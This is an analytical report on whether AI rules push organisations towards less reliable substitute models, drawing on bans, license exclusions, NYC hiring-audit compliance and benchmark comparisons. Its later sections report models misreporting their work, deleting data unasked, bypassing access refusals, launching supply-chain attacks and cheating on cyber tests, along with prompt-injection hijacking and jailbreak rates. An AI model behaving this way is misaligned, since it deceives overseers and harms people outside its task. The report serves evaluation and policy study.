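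Sudden bans provide some of the best evidence on these choices. Users don't choose when a ban starts, so researchers can compare how their behaviour changes afterwards with how it changes among similar people elsewhere who kept access.

### Italy without ChatGPT

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT, which OpenAI had launched the previous November. The authority saw no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data to train its models. The block lasted four weeks and was unrelated to the amount of compute used to train the model.

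Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported within weeks of Italy's ChatGPT ban that Italian programmers' output fell by around 50 percent in the first two business days after it and then recovered. They compared more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. The 50 percent figure refers only to the chance that a programmer published a finished software release on a given day. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, that chance fell by about 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4 percent. Broader measures of activity showed no significant change, and users without an affiliation showed none on any measure.

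The two economists have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison group, and examines the four working days before and after the ban. They find no significant overall effect on output, except that Italians closed fewer issues (reported bugs and requests). Less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, became about 2 percentage points more likely to produce something on a given day, from an average of 23 percent. Project owners also accepted more of these users' proposed changes.

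One explanation is that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that they struggled to fix. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite an analysis in which 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect. They also acknowledge that ChatGPT might have been a distraction.

A longer study reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it. Italians' productivity, measured by new projects, saved changes to code and proposed changes, fell by 6.4 percent during the ban. Among the quarter of users with the newest accounts, it fell by 15.2 percent and had not fully recovered four weeks after access returned. More experienced users' productivity didn't change significantly.

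Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short to capture the effect on software development, which proceeds in cycles of design, coding and testing. That can't be the whole explanation, because their overall result also holds for the first week of the ban alone. The two studies also define inexperience differently and use different comparison countries. One counts how much programmers did, while the other mainly measures whether they did anything on a given day. It is therefore unclear whether beginners worked better or worse without ChatGPT.

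Both studies include evidence on what programmers used instead of ChatGPT. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, remained available in Italy. If many programmers had switched to it, their output should have fallen less in programming languages that Copilot fully supported. Bonabi and colleagues estimate that productivity fell by 5.2 percent in projects written in those languages and by 8.5 percent in projects written in others. This fits with switching, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the two declines differ, and they conclude that there was no substantial switch. Copilot required a paid subscription, whereas ChatGPT had been free.

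Programmers had few alternative tools. Kreitmeir and Raschky list Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard among those that were still accessible, but Google didn't launch Bard in the EU until July 2023, and Anthropic didn't launch Claude in Europe until May 2024.

Many Italians instead looked for ways to keep using ChatGPT. A virtual private network (VPN) can make a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the ban, Google's index of VPN searches in Italy was 52 points higher than Kreitmeir and Raschky's statistical model predicted it would have been without the ban, and it averaged 21 points higher over the week. Use of unlisted entry points to Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9 percent. Searching for a VPN doesn't prove that someone used one. Many employers forbid such tools on their networks, so people may have got around the block mostly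 on their own devices.

Someone who gets around the ban with a VPN is still using the same model, so *m* is about one. The ban gives no protection in that case, and an employer may not know that its staff are still using the tool. The Italian evidence therefore suggests that people evaded the ban or went without the tool more than they switched to other models. But ChatGPT had few rivals at the time, and organisations now have many more models to choose from.

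### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

The suspension of Anthropic's frontier models in the summer of 2026 is a more recent test. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Three days later the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the closely related Mythos 5. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying, and that it understood officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online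 after a two-week government standoff*).

The easiest substitute was another Anthropic model. According to AI Central's *Grounded*, by the evening of the order, software that called Fable 5 received an error message directing users to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous top model for general use. Customers who followed that advice moved to a weaker model, but one that Anthropic had tested and was already selling.

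More worryingly, customers may have left for open-weight Chinese models, which American regulators can't easily supervise. The best public data come from OpenRouter, a service that lets customers send requests to many companies' models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an online essay, calculates each company's weekly share of the text that customers sent through the service. It concludes that GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai, took most of the share that Anthropic lost.

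| Share of OpenRouter traffic | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| GLM (Z.ai) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |

These figures are weak evidence for that conclusion. Anthropic's share fell by 3.1 percentage points from its peak, but that peak came in the week it launched Fable 5. Compared with the week before the launch, the fall was only 1.5 points. Total traffic on OpenRouter was growing, so Anthropic's models handled about a fifth more text in the last week of June than in the first.

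GLM grew by about as much as the other four Chinese companies shrank. The five together had 67.6 percent of traffic in the week of the order and 65.8 percent two weeks later. These totals show no net shift to the Chinese companies in the table, though some users may have moved from Claude to GLM while others moved from DeepSeek to American models. Companies that the essay doesn't list gained almost five percentage points, and some of those may be Chinese.

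The daily figures suggest the suspension mattered even less. In the three days after the order, traffic to GLM's existing model was below its usual level of about 63 billion tokens a day, partly because two of those days were a weekend. Traffic jumped to 231 billion on June 16, the day Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 at about a tenth of Fable 5's price. Customers who urgently needed to replace Fable 5 would not have waited four days for a new product. However, the essay's data are rough. It puts GLM's share in early June at zero, although its daily figures imply nearly 2 percent.

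Even if everyone who left Anthropic after the peak went to GLM because of the order, the switching share would be 3.1 out of 20.7 points, or 15 percent of Anthropic's traffic on the service. That is just below 17 percent, the share at which a rule with *r* at 20 percent backfires if the substitute is twice as harmful. The estimate is also for customers who can change models very easily, since OpenRouter exists for that purpose.

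Two other circumstances make the suspension an unusual test. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI, an obvious alternative, to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which should have made Chinese models more attractive. But customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, and few had built it into their work. An order against a model that companies had relied on for a year would probably have caused much more switching.

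### A shift that price had already started

Chinese models were gaining users months before the order. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* cites a CNBC report that their share of OpenRouter usage had been above 30 percent every week since February 8, compared with an average of 11 percent the year before. An OpenRouter employee said that Chinese open-source models cost 60 to 90 percent less. The startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive said this saved millions. *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026), published in February, gives a much higher figure than CNBC's peak of 46 percent. The two reports may be counting different things, but both date the rise to months before the suspension.

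The trend continued after Fable 5 came back. Fortune (2026) reports that Chinese models processed a record 58 percent of the tokens that American companies sent through OpenRouter in mid-July, and attributes this to price and performance. The suspension may have encouraged some companies to try a Chinese model and keep using it, but we can't tell how many from the trend alone.

OpenRouter's customers are also a small part of the market. Ramp, which provides payment cards and expense software, tracks what American businesses pay for. Its *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that 43.5 percent of them paid Anthropic in July 2026, up 1.1 percentage points from June. Only 6.1 percent of businesses using AI used services like OpenRouter, which give access to open-weight and some Chinese models. First-time buyers were still choosing the American companies. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July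 2026*, based on another company's card payments, also found that Anthropic overtook OpenAI that month.

Payment records can miss some switching. A company may keep its Claude subscription while sending part of its work to a cheaper model, and a free open-weight model running on the company's own computers wouldn't appear in the records. Still, if the suspension had driven many businesses away from Anthropic, its customer numbers would probably not have grown in the month after the suspension ended.

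In the month after businesses regained access to Fable 5, it accounted for only 6 percent of the tokens that businesses in Ramp's data bought from Anthropic. Opus 4.8 accounted for 28 percent of their July spending on Anthropic's models, according to figures that Willison reproduces. Ramp attributes Fable 5's low share to its price, which was roughly twice that of OpenAI's flagship. Another reason may be that Anthropic brought the model back with new limits. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, reports that some routine requests, including coding and debugging, would go to Opus 4.8 instead.

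Ramp's August figures suggest that many companies choose less capable models without pressure from regulators. In *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, Ramp's economist describes businesses that set a cheaper model as the default for all staff because it performs well enough. The most advanced American models' share of the tokens these businesses bought rose to 53 percent, then fell to 45 percent. Most of the growth came from cheaper models by OpenAI and Anthropic, not from Chinese ones. Attributing a downgrade to regulation therefore requires evidence that the business would not have made the same choice to save money.

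### Models that companies kept out of Europe

A developer can also withhold a model from a region whose rules it dislikes, which leaves organisations there with the other models available. In July 2024, Meta told Axios that it would withhold an upcoming multimodal Llama model, which handles images as well as text, from the EU. It blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". The main dispute was over data protection. A month earlier, Meta had paused plans to train its models on European users' posts after the Irish regulator objected.

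When Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, its licence did not give people living in the EU or companies based there any rights to the two models that could read images. European customers could still use products that others had built with them. Meta repeated the exclusion for Llama 4 in April 2025, and since every Llama 4 model could read images, European companies had no right to build on any of them.

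The AI Act's compute threshold, above which models face heavier duties, is a poor explanation for this. Llama 3.1 405B is well above the threshold, and Meta made it available in Europe within days of the announcement. The larger of the two withheld Llama 3.2 models was based on a text model with 70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens. By the usual formula, training that text model took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, though this excludes the later image training.

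Other companies have withheld AI products from Europe for reasons unrelated to compute. Google delayed Bard after questions from the Irish data-protection regulator. Apple said in June 2024 that it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features because of the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, and brought them to European iPhones the following spring. Companies in such disputes have an interest in making regulation look burdensome, and a product may also be late because it isn't ready. Meta planned to offer its multimodal model in Britain, where data-protection law is similar, so it seems to have objected to how EU regulators applied the law as much as to the law itself.

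European companies could still use Llama's text-only models, or image-reading models that other developers released around the same time, such as Mistral's Pixtral and Alibaba's Qwen2-VL. Whether these alternatives were worse depended on what a company needed. A business that wanted to read scanned invoices may have found Pixtral just as good, but one that had already built its software around Llama had to start again or wait. Meta's decision shows that regulation can reduce the choice of models, but it doesn't show how many organisations then picked a less reliable one.

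### Employers that decide a law doesn't cover them

An organisation may not need to change its model if it can decide whether a rule applies to it. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Employers that use such software must commission a yearly independent audit for racial and gender bias, publish a summary of it and tell candidates about the software. The law applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, it does not cover an employer that treats the software's score as one factor among several and gives it no more weight than any other.

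Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports, from fewer than 5 percent of the employers, and 13 notices to candidates. Some of the other employers may not have used software covered by the law, and others may have decided that a person made the real decision. An outsider can't distinguish these cases from violations, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

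Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. A ratio of 0.8 means that the tool selects people from one group at 80 percent of the rate for the group with the highest rate. By a common rule of thumb, a lower ratio suggests possible discrimination. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result could also reconsider how much weight it gave the tool, conclude that the law didn't apply, and publish nothing.

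The city did little to check whether companies complied. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

An employer that reclassifies its software keeps the same tool, so *m* is about one and applicants are no worse off than without the law. Reclassifying does mean that fewer tools are audited. The law could do harm only indirectly, for instance if applicants assumed that the city had checked every tool. It could do some good if employers avoided it by actually giving human judgment more weight, and if the people were less biased than the software.

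The European AI Act contains a similar choice. It treats AI as high-risk in listed areas such as recruitment, education and access to essential services. Under Article 6(3), however, a provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights because it does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
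- detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human review
- prepares material for somebody else's assessment.

This exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. A provider that claims the exemption must record its reasoning before selling the system and show it to the authorities on request. It faces a fine if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. New York doesn't require an employer to explain why it thinks the law doesn't apply.

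The high-risk duties have not yet taken effect, so there is no European equivalent of the New York count. An earlier study suggests that the Act may leave a lot of room for interpretation. In *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, the German organisation appliedAI (2023) tried to classify 106 business systems under a draft of the Act. It judged 18 percent to be high-risk and 42 percent not, and couldn't decide on the other 40 percent. The final text added the exemption, which settles some of those cases and makes others more debatable.

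Article 6(3) could lead companies to replace products as well as relabel them. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants might replace it with a simpler tool that only sorts applications by date and job title. The simpler tool would be less capable, but a recruiter would have to read the applications and make more of the decisions. Under this type of rule, companies can sometimes avoid the duties by removing the feature that caused the concern.

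### What managers say they would do

In *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns and Intent to Adopt AI?*, Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2024) showed more than a thousand American managers information about different possible AI regulations and asked them about their plans. They ran the experiment online and chose at random what each manager read, so differences in the answers should reflect the information and not the kind of company the manager worked for.

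Managers who read about regulation gave more importance to safety, privacy, discrimination and transparency, but they were less willing to adopt AI. They also planned to spend more on developing an AI strategy and less on AI software and staff training. The effect on adoption is that organisations would use less AI, rather than switch to worse models. The planned cut in training is more relevant to the critics' claim, because badly trained employees could make more mistakes even with the same software. However, these are all intentions, and managers who have just read about a new law may be more cautious in a questionnaire than they would be a few months later, when competitors are using AI.

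Business surveys have larger gaps. In 2025, Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, asked about 600 companies with at least 20 employees what was holding back their use of AI. About half named legal uncertainty, and about half a lack of technical knowledge. Companies could choose several obstacles, so the answers don't show how many would have adopted AI if the law had been clearer. Bitkom also campaigns for lighter regulation, though that doesn't make its figures wrong.

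Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, has no such interest. It surveys companies that have considered AI but don't use it, and they have most often given a lack of expertise as the reason. Many also mention unclear legal consequences and worries about data protection. Because these companies don't use AI, we can't tell from their answers whether others have settled for a worse model.

To measure substitution, researchers would have to ask companies which model they wanted, which one they used instead, and whether they would have made the same choice without the rule. The last question is essential because a company may have switched for another reason. For example, one of Ramp's customers that made a cheaper model its default to save money could truthfully report a downgrade.

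## Comparative tests: are the substitute models less reliable?

An organisation that can't get a covered model, or decides against one, has three likely substitutes: a smaller model from the same developer, an older model, or an open-weight model from a developer outside the rule. Researchers have tested all three kinds against leading models. The tests measure how often a model fails, not how much harm results. If people catch both models' mistakes equally often, and the mistakes do about the same harm, dividing one failure rate by the other gives a rough value for *m*.

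### Errors on difficult work

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, runs the same benchmarks on many models. The table below combines its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) and its July *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026). Each cell gives the substitute's failure rate, then the stronger model's, then the ratio between them.

| Test | Smaller: GPT-5.4 mini against GPT-5.5 | Older: Claude Opus 4.6 against Opus 4.8 | Open-weight: GLM-5.2 against GPT-5.5 |
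|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 27%, 19% (1.4) | 21%, 13% (1.6) | 25%, 19% (1.3) |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 59%, 22% (2.7) | 40%, 39% (1.0) | 58%, 22% (2.7) |
| Expert science problems (FrontierScience) | 26%, 21% (1.2) | 28%, 21% (1.4) | 26%, 21% (1.2) |
| Graduate science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 13%, 4.5% (2.9) | 9%, 9% (1.0) | 9%, 4.5% (1.9) |

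Nine of the twelve ratios are below 2, and none is below 1. Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance, since the margins of error are typically two to four percentage points. The older model loses the least reliability, with about the same failure rate as its successor on two of the four tests.

The first column exaggerates what would happen if a developer trimmed a model to stay under a threshold. GPT-5.4 mini comes from an earlier generation than GPT-5.5, so the comparison reflects age as well as size. The downgrade is also large, since CAISI's overall score for GPT-5.4 mini is slightly below that of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI places about eight months behind the best American models. In the notch model, a developer avoiding a light rule gives up at most about a fifth of its compute, which should reduce performance far less.

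Customers may also underestimate how much worse a substitute is. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's set, which includes private tests that developers could not have trained on, it performed similarly to GPT-5, released eight months earlier. GLM-5.2's largest shortfall in the table is on PortBench, one of those private tests.

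### Knowing when not to answer

A wrong answer usually does more damage than no answer, so reliability also depends on whether a model declines questions it can't answer correctly. Lexin Zhou and co-authors reported in *Nature* in 2024 that, in three families of language models, the larger and more heavily trained versions answered more questions correctly but declined fewer, so more of their failures were plausible mistakes rather than refusals. The newest model they tested was GPT-4, which is now very old.

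OpenAI's results for GPT-5, published in August 2025, show a similar effect of size. The company asked its models short factual questions without letting them search the web.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, thinking version | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| GPT-5 mini, thinking version | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini, an earlier small model | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The smaller GPT-5 model answered far fewer questions correctly, but it also gave fewer wrong answers because it declined to answer about half of them. Measured across all questions, *m* is 0.65. Among the questions each model answered, the smaller model was wrong 54 percent of the time and the larger one 42 percent, so *m* is 1.3. A company might do better with the smaller model if it has staff to handle the unanswered questions, but it would not if it repeats each question until the model answers.

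The two small models differ far more than Zhou's findings or their size would suggest. They gave about the same number of correct answers, but o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong ones. Whatever OpenAI changed in training between them mattered more here than the difference in size between GPT-5 and its mini version.

Newer models also seem more honest about their own work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When a task needed a search tool that wasn't working, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra did. In coding tasks, Sol misreported its work four times as often, for example by claiming to have run a check that it hadn't. OpenAI chose these tasks to provoke dishonesty, so the ratios are weak evidence of how the models compare in ordinary use. OpenAI also found that, in conversations where users had complained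 about a factual error, Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than Sol.

### Ordinary use and longer tasks

The closest thing to a test on everyday work is OpenAI's replay of 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. Sol and Astra each took the next turn, with another model simulating the tools, and an automated monitor checked for conduct the user hadn't authorised or would object to. It flagged minor problems, such as overstating success, in 19.5 percent of Sol's turns and 13.6 percent of Astra's. It flagged serious problems, such as deleting stored data without asking, only 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra.

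For a customer who stays with the older model, that implies an *m* of about 1.4 for minor problems and 2.1 for serious ones. The 2.1 figure is based on few cases and on OpenAI's own monitor. Astra also showed signs of treating the task as a possible test 9.6 percent of the time, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol, and this might have improved its behaviour. Astra's advantage remained when OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such signs.

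Measurements by the testing organisation METR explain why a moderately weaker model can fail noticeably more often. METR estimates the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete 50 percent of the time and 80 percent of the time. In late 2025, its first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent and only 27 minutes at 80 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a shorter 50 percent figure, 2 hours 42 minutes, but a slightly longer 80 percent figure, 32 minutes. The margins of error are wide, but the comparison suggests that a model that can complete longer tasks half the time isn't necessarily more reliable.

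METR's method assumes that the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time a task doubles in length. Opus 4.5's odds fall from 4 to 1 on 27-minute tasks to even on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes. That is about 3.4 doublings, so each one divides the odds by about 1.5. A substitute that can manage tasks only half as long would therefore have odds of 4 ÷ 1.5, or about 2.7 to 1, on a 27-minute task. Halving the manageable task length is a big loss of capability, but the substitute would fail 27 percent of the time instead of 20 percent, an increase of only about a third (*m* is about 1.4).

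### Hijacked agents

An agent that reads emails or web pages may come across instructions an attacker has planted there. If it obeys them, it could send out the user's passwords or run malicious software. In published tests, models differ more on this hazard than on any other.

NIST's 2025 press release *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers three DeepSeek models and four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow planted instructions. In a simulated office, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

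GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, hidden in emails, calendar events and documents, and none of them hijacked it. CAISI then used an automated system to develop new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American ones. The figure of 12 therefore doesn't apply to every recent Chinese model.

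Older American models are also easier to hijack than new ones. The security company Gray Swan tested Sol and Astra on 1,810 attacks from its public contests. OpenAI reports that the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 27.0 percent for Sol and 8.5 percent for Astra.

More capable models are not always more secure. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. They succeeded at least once against every model. Success rates differed sharply between models but did not consistently fall as capability rose. Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on the less robust ones too, but not the other way round. An organisation that moves to a less robust model is therefore exposed to attacks that criminals developed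 for more robust ones.

### Requests for harmful help

A model's compliance with malicious requests matters when the user intends to commit a crime. In CAISI's 2025 test, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round refusals. The American models complied with 8 percent on average, and TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives a range of 5 to 12 percent. CAISI did not repeat this test on DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026, when it measured only capability and cost.

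GLM-5.2's results were again mixed. It refused most of 30 malicious questions about hacking, even when CAISI used jailbreaks, which often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of ten tasks in which an agent had to build a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models.

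CAISI tested the American models with their developers' extra filters and GLM-5.2 with none, so the comparison was not quite like for like. Testing GLM-5.2 without filters is realistic for someone who downloads it and runs it privately, but a company offering it to customers could add its own filters. A criminal with a downloaded copy can remove the refusals altogether, so even a model with a perfect refusal score would offer limited protection.

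An older closed model is also easier to misuse than its successor, because developers keep improving their safeguards. For example, the time that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) needed to find a jailbreak that worked on almost any request rose roughly 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government press release from December 2025.

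None of these ratios can be used directly in the break-even formula, because a hospital that switches from Claude to GLM-5.2 does not add to malicious use. For misuse, the relevant *s* is the share of malicious use that moves because of the rule, and criminals can download GLM-5.2 whether or not California regulates Claude. The rule would increase this danger mainly if it led developers to release more such models, or criminals to discover them.

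### Whether to trust the evaluator

CAISI is part of the US government, which wants customers to buy American AI. Announcing the 2025 results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation carried out an instruction in President Trump's AI Action Plan to study Chinese models.

CAISI's later reports are fairly even-handed. CAISI called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and credited it with resisting hijacking attempts. It also found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in 2025 it had found DeepSeek more expensive. Britain's AISI, which has less at stake, reached broadly similar conclusions about capability. It found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks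 as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

CAISI's choice of what to publish is harder to check. It published reports on two Chinese models in July 2026, a month after the reported instruction to stop publishing, which De Mooy describes. If CAISI reported in detail only on foreign models, the public would learn more about their weaknesses than about those of American models.

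### More capable models can do more damage

For the most serious harms, a weaker substitute may be safer because it can't carry out the attack. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, the second Chinese model CAISI assessed in July, did nothing to stop it from attempting offensive cyber work. But when tested on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never produced an exploit that would let an attacker run any code they liked. The strongest models, with their outside filters switched off, did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

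On an easier test, the weaker model could be more useful to a criminal. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network without active defenders, which a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, and the best closed model in seven. If the filters on the public version of that closed model stop a share *q* of attacks, its success rate falls to 0.7 × (1 − *q*), which is below Kimi K3's 0.1 once *q* is above 86 percent. So *m* could exceed one for attacks that both models can manage if the filters are good, but it is zero for attacks that only the stronger model can manage, unless the filters stop every attempt.

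AISI's hardest simulation, Zero Energy, had no planted route for an intruder. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The network had no security team watching it, and a configuration error let the models start with more access than AISI intended. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, as Help Net Security notes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), but all three models took the same test.

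A capable model can also cause harm that nobody requested. One example is a supply-chain attack, in which an intruder plants malicious code in software that other people use. In tests that AISI reported in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). For someone who keeps using Sol, *m* is 0.22 on this test.

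The conditions were unusual:

- The models were working on difficult security challenges that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident.
- The whole environment was a simulation. Other language models played the part of the tools and websites, and the attacks reached nothing real.
- AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity.
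- Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference. OpenAI reports that Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs when AISI's instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. It isn't clear why the first figure, 12 percent, is so much lower than 29.2 percent, but the two may come from different versions of the test. Astra also often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and AISI can't yet tell how much this affected its behaviour.

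By contrast, on two measures in OpenAI's own tests, staying with the older model, Sol, would be more dangerous than moving to Astra. OpenAI gave both models nearly impossible hacking problems and placed a tempting but forbidden target nearby. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the target in 55.4 percent of runs and Astra in none. In simulated office work, after an explicit warning or access refusal, Sol looked for a way round it in 64 percent of cases and Astra in 19 percent, an *m* of 3.4.

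The two sets of results are partly compatible. AISI's headline figure counts completed attacks, and Sol may have been willing to attack but unable to finish. That can't fully explain the difference, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity of all kinds more often than Sol. A model can evidently behave better than its predecessor in most situations but worse in some.

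Separate AISI tests suggest that models' tendency to break rules has been fairly stable while their ability has grown. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that Sol broke the rules to get a result in 12.6 percent of cybersecurity tests, compared with 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 14.1 percent for the still older GPT-5.4. If the newest models broke rules just as often but could do more each time, the harm per use would rise.

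Such behaviour also occurs outside simulations. AISI (2026) disclosed that during one of its own cyber tests in July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet, across 10 of 122 runs. The institute later investigated why one of the agents, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack.

### Size or safety work?

A rule that leads developers to build smaller models has a different effect from one that leads them to do less safety work, but most comparisons don't separate the two effects. An older model is usually both weaker and less carefully trained, and Chinese open-weight models differ from GPT-5.5 in size, age, safety training and outside filters.

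The GPT-5.6 family allows a cleaner comparison because OpenAI released Sol alongside two less capable models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI tested these three models and Astra on medical questions and on office tasks with traps that could lead to unauthorised purchases, leaked data or other unwanted results. It ran the office tasks with and without a written policy on when the model should ask for the user's approval.

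| Model | Medical score (HealthBench Professional) | Unwanted results without the policy | Unwanted results with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7 | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57.7 | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Within the GPT-5.6 family, the less capable models had somewhat worse medical scores but did not consistently produce more unwanted results. With the policy, Terra and Luna both did slightly better than Sol, which gives an *m* of 0.7 for Terra and 0.9 for Luna. The policy cut Sol's rate of unwanted results by more than half without changing the model's size. After OpenAI trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions, Astra improved much more than it would have been possible to improve by switching among Sol, Terra and Luna.

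Safety work also seems to explain much of the difference between Chinese models. GLM-5.2 is more capable than R1-0528 and far harder to hijack, but CAISI also found it more robust than other open-weight models of its time. The two small OpenAI models that differed so much in their wrong answers fit the same pattern. The evidence is imperfect because nobody outside OpenAI knows how training differed within the GPT-5.6 family, and no developer has published models that are identical except for safety work.

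If safety work matters more than size, making a model slightly smaller should do little harm by itself. But a developer that goes below the threshold to skip the tests and safety training could produce a much worse model, even if it is no smaller than its competitors' models.

### Estimates of relative harm

The figures below are judgements based on these tests. "Unsafe agents" covers agents that attackers hijack and agents that exceed their instructions in ordinary office work.

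| Substitute | Ordinary errors | Unsafe agents | Catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, same developer | About 1 for a slight trim, up to 3 for a "mini" model | 0.7 to 1.1 | Below 1 |
| Older model, same developer | 1 to 2 | 2 to 5 | Probably below 1, but OpenAI's tests conflict with AISI's |
| Open-weight model from outside the rule | 1.2 to 2.7 | Slightly above 1 to 12 | Below 1 for the hardest attacks, possibly above 1 for easier ones |

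The evidence is fairly firm that *m* is above one for ordinary errors in older and open-weight models. Several kinds of test show this, and the government results don't depend on developers' own claims. The size of *m* is much less certain, because benchmarks are harder than most office work and a customer may give a weaker model only the tasks it can handle. At an *m* of 1.5, a rule that made covered use 20 percent safer would backfire only if more than 29 percent of use switched. There is no good evidence that *m* differs from one for a model trimmed slightly to fit under a threshold.

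The critics' case is strongest on hijacking. At an *m* of 12, the same rule would increase this kind of harm if as little as 2 percent of use switched. But that value of *m* comes from one 2025 model, and GLM-5.2 shows that a developer outside the American rules can do much better.

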